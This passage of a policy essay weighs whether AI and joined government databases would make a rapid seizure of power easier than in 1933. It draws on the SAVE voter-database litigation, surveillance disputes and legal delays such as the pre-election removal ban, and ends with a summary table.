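The Enabling Act of 1933 had five articles, and anyone could read them and see what they did. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may eventually draft and interpret most legislation, leaving citizens with laws they cannot understand without AI. A minister could then hide a transfer of power in a very long text.

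AI could also make it cheaper to challenge a government in court. But the dispute over SAVE suggests the cost of writing legal documents is often not the main obstacle. The League of Women Voters, a civic group, and other plaintiffs sued in September 2025. In November the judge refused to block the system temporarily because they had not shown it would cause them irreparable harm, and they did not win until June 2026. On 4 September the appeals court declined to suspend that ruling, but three weeks later the Supreme Court suspended it by six votes to three, finding that the claims "likely lack merit" (CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*).

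The plaintiffs spent most of that time waiting for judges. By contrast, the law firm Perkins Coie won temporary protection in six days because Trump's order was already damaging the firm.

Plaintiffs must also show that they have a right to sue. In March 2026 Trump ordered Homeland Security to compile a "Citizenship List" of voters in each state, and several states sued. In August the Supreme Court let the order proceed. According to JURIST's *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order* (2026), the Court called the order "an internal directive from the President to his subordinates". The Court thought judges probably could not decide the states' claims, partly because the order required nothing of anyone outside the executive branch. If the subordinates were AI agents, an internal order might harm people almost as soon as the president signed it, leaving less time to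 sue beforehand. This is a guess, since no court has considered such a case.

AI would also help the government's lawyers. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the June ruling partly because the government had raised its central arguments only after losing. A tool that checked for missing arguments would have helped the government more than the League in that case.

AI probably gives neither side a large advantage in court. The government's main advantage is that it acts first, so its opponents must persuade a judge to stop it.

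### Pressure to conform

In 1933, people conformed partly because of what they saw others do. Even with informers, the Nazis could monitor only a small part of what people said.

Kulveit and his colleagues argue that AI will make surveillance more extensive and accurate, and that a state might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. They rely on earlier writing about digital repression and do not measure these effects. Such monitoring could change people's behaviour even if it was inaccurate, as long as they believed it worked. It would act like the decree in the threshold example, which made refusal riskier for everyone.

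The evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows only that the means are becoming available. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether the military could use Claude for mass domestic surveillance, but this does not show that anyone did so. The League's lawsuit also described a "USCIS Data Lake", a wider pool of records at the immigration service. Biometric Update's *Trump administration accused of creating illegal citizenship database* reports that the pool included Social Security numbers and biometric data. This account comes from the complaint, whistleblowers and press reports, so it is weaker evidence than the court's findings about SAVE.

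Monitoring could make public conformity more common but less reliable as evidence of what people think. If Kuran is right that people hide their dislike of a strong government, a system that reads public posts would mostly collect insincere praise. The ruler would learn little about people's real opinions, and citizens would find it harder to learn that others shared their doubts. A government that could read private messages would learn much more.

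Private messages are also the main way technology could weaken the pressure. In Northeim, the Nazis took over the clubs where people had talked freely. People today can talk without a hall or a chairman, and a union could send a strike call to its members even if every newspaper had closed. Messaging apps made this possible before modern AI. AI could also give groups without staff translation, legal advice and help with organising, but how much difference this would make is a guess.

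Two of the earlier cases give reason to doubt that private coordination would always help resistance. Turkey treated the use of ByLock as evidence of disloyalty, so a private channel protects its users best when ordinary people use it too. The American law firms that settled on the same day may have been talking to one another, and people who consult privately may agree to give in rather than refuse.

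### Time to react

Hitler took control of governments faster than of their civil services. Held's government in Bavaria had less than a day to respond to the Nazi demands, but the civil service purge took years. Kulveit and his colleagues argue that AI could shorten this second stage, because it can put new regulations into effect "almost instantly" and apply them more consistently than people do.

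SAVE is partial evidence for this, although it is not AI. It returns results in a few seconds to several days, depending partly on whether a person has to step in. States had scanned more than 33 million voters when the League sued in September 2025 and at least 67 million by the June ruling, so about half the scanning took place while the case was in court.

State officials still have to act on the result of a scan before a registration is cancelled, and federal law forbids them to remove voters systematically in the 90 days before an election. The Supreme Court restored the system less than 40 days before the 3 November election, so CBS News expected the decision to have little effect on that vote. This ban protects voters without depending on anyone's courage or slowness, unlike the delays that saved Kurt Büttner's job.

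Narayanan and Kapoor mention a comparable rule in finance. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which limit trading when prices move too sharply. A legislature could likewise require a delay before an automated decision takes away someone's job, benefit or vote.

Such rules have two weaknesses. The ban on systematic removals still allows states to check voters individually, as Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in her dissent. If each check takes seconds, a state could check many voters this way in 90 days. A government that controls lawmaking could also repeal the delay, as Hitler's cabinet could have done after the Enabling Act.

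Centralised systems can also help people trying to stop a government. In 1933 a judge would have had to reach hundreds of personnel offices to halt the purge, whereas Judge Sooknanan needed only one order against one system. But the Supreme Court restored that system just as easily, so the speed of a centralised system helps whoever makes the final decision.

In the table, a verdict of "stronger" means that AI, or the databases it would use, would make a rapid seizure of power easier.

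| Condition | Documented in 2025–2026 | Argued | Guess | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | The US government joined databases and let states check voters in bulk; some states removed citizens by mistake | AI will make surveillance wider and more accurate | AI could infer political loyalty from unstructured records | Stronger, but so far because of joined databases, not AI |
| Legal cover | Plaintiffs won after nine months, and the Supreme Court suspended the ruling three months later | AI could make laws too complex for citizens to follow | Cheaper drafting would help both sides | Little change |
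| Pressure to conform | Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over the use of AI for mass surveillance | AI could predict unrest and stop it early | Private coordination would help some groups refuse and others give in | Probably stronger, on weak evidence |
| Time to react | About half the voter scans took place while the lawsuit was pending | AI could put new rules into effect almost instantly, though adoption may take decades | AI agents could carry out an internal order before anyone could sue | Stronger where offices automate, unless the law fixes a delay |
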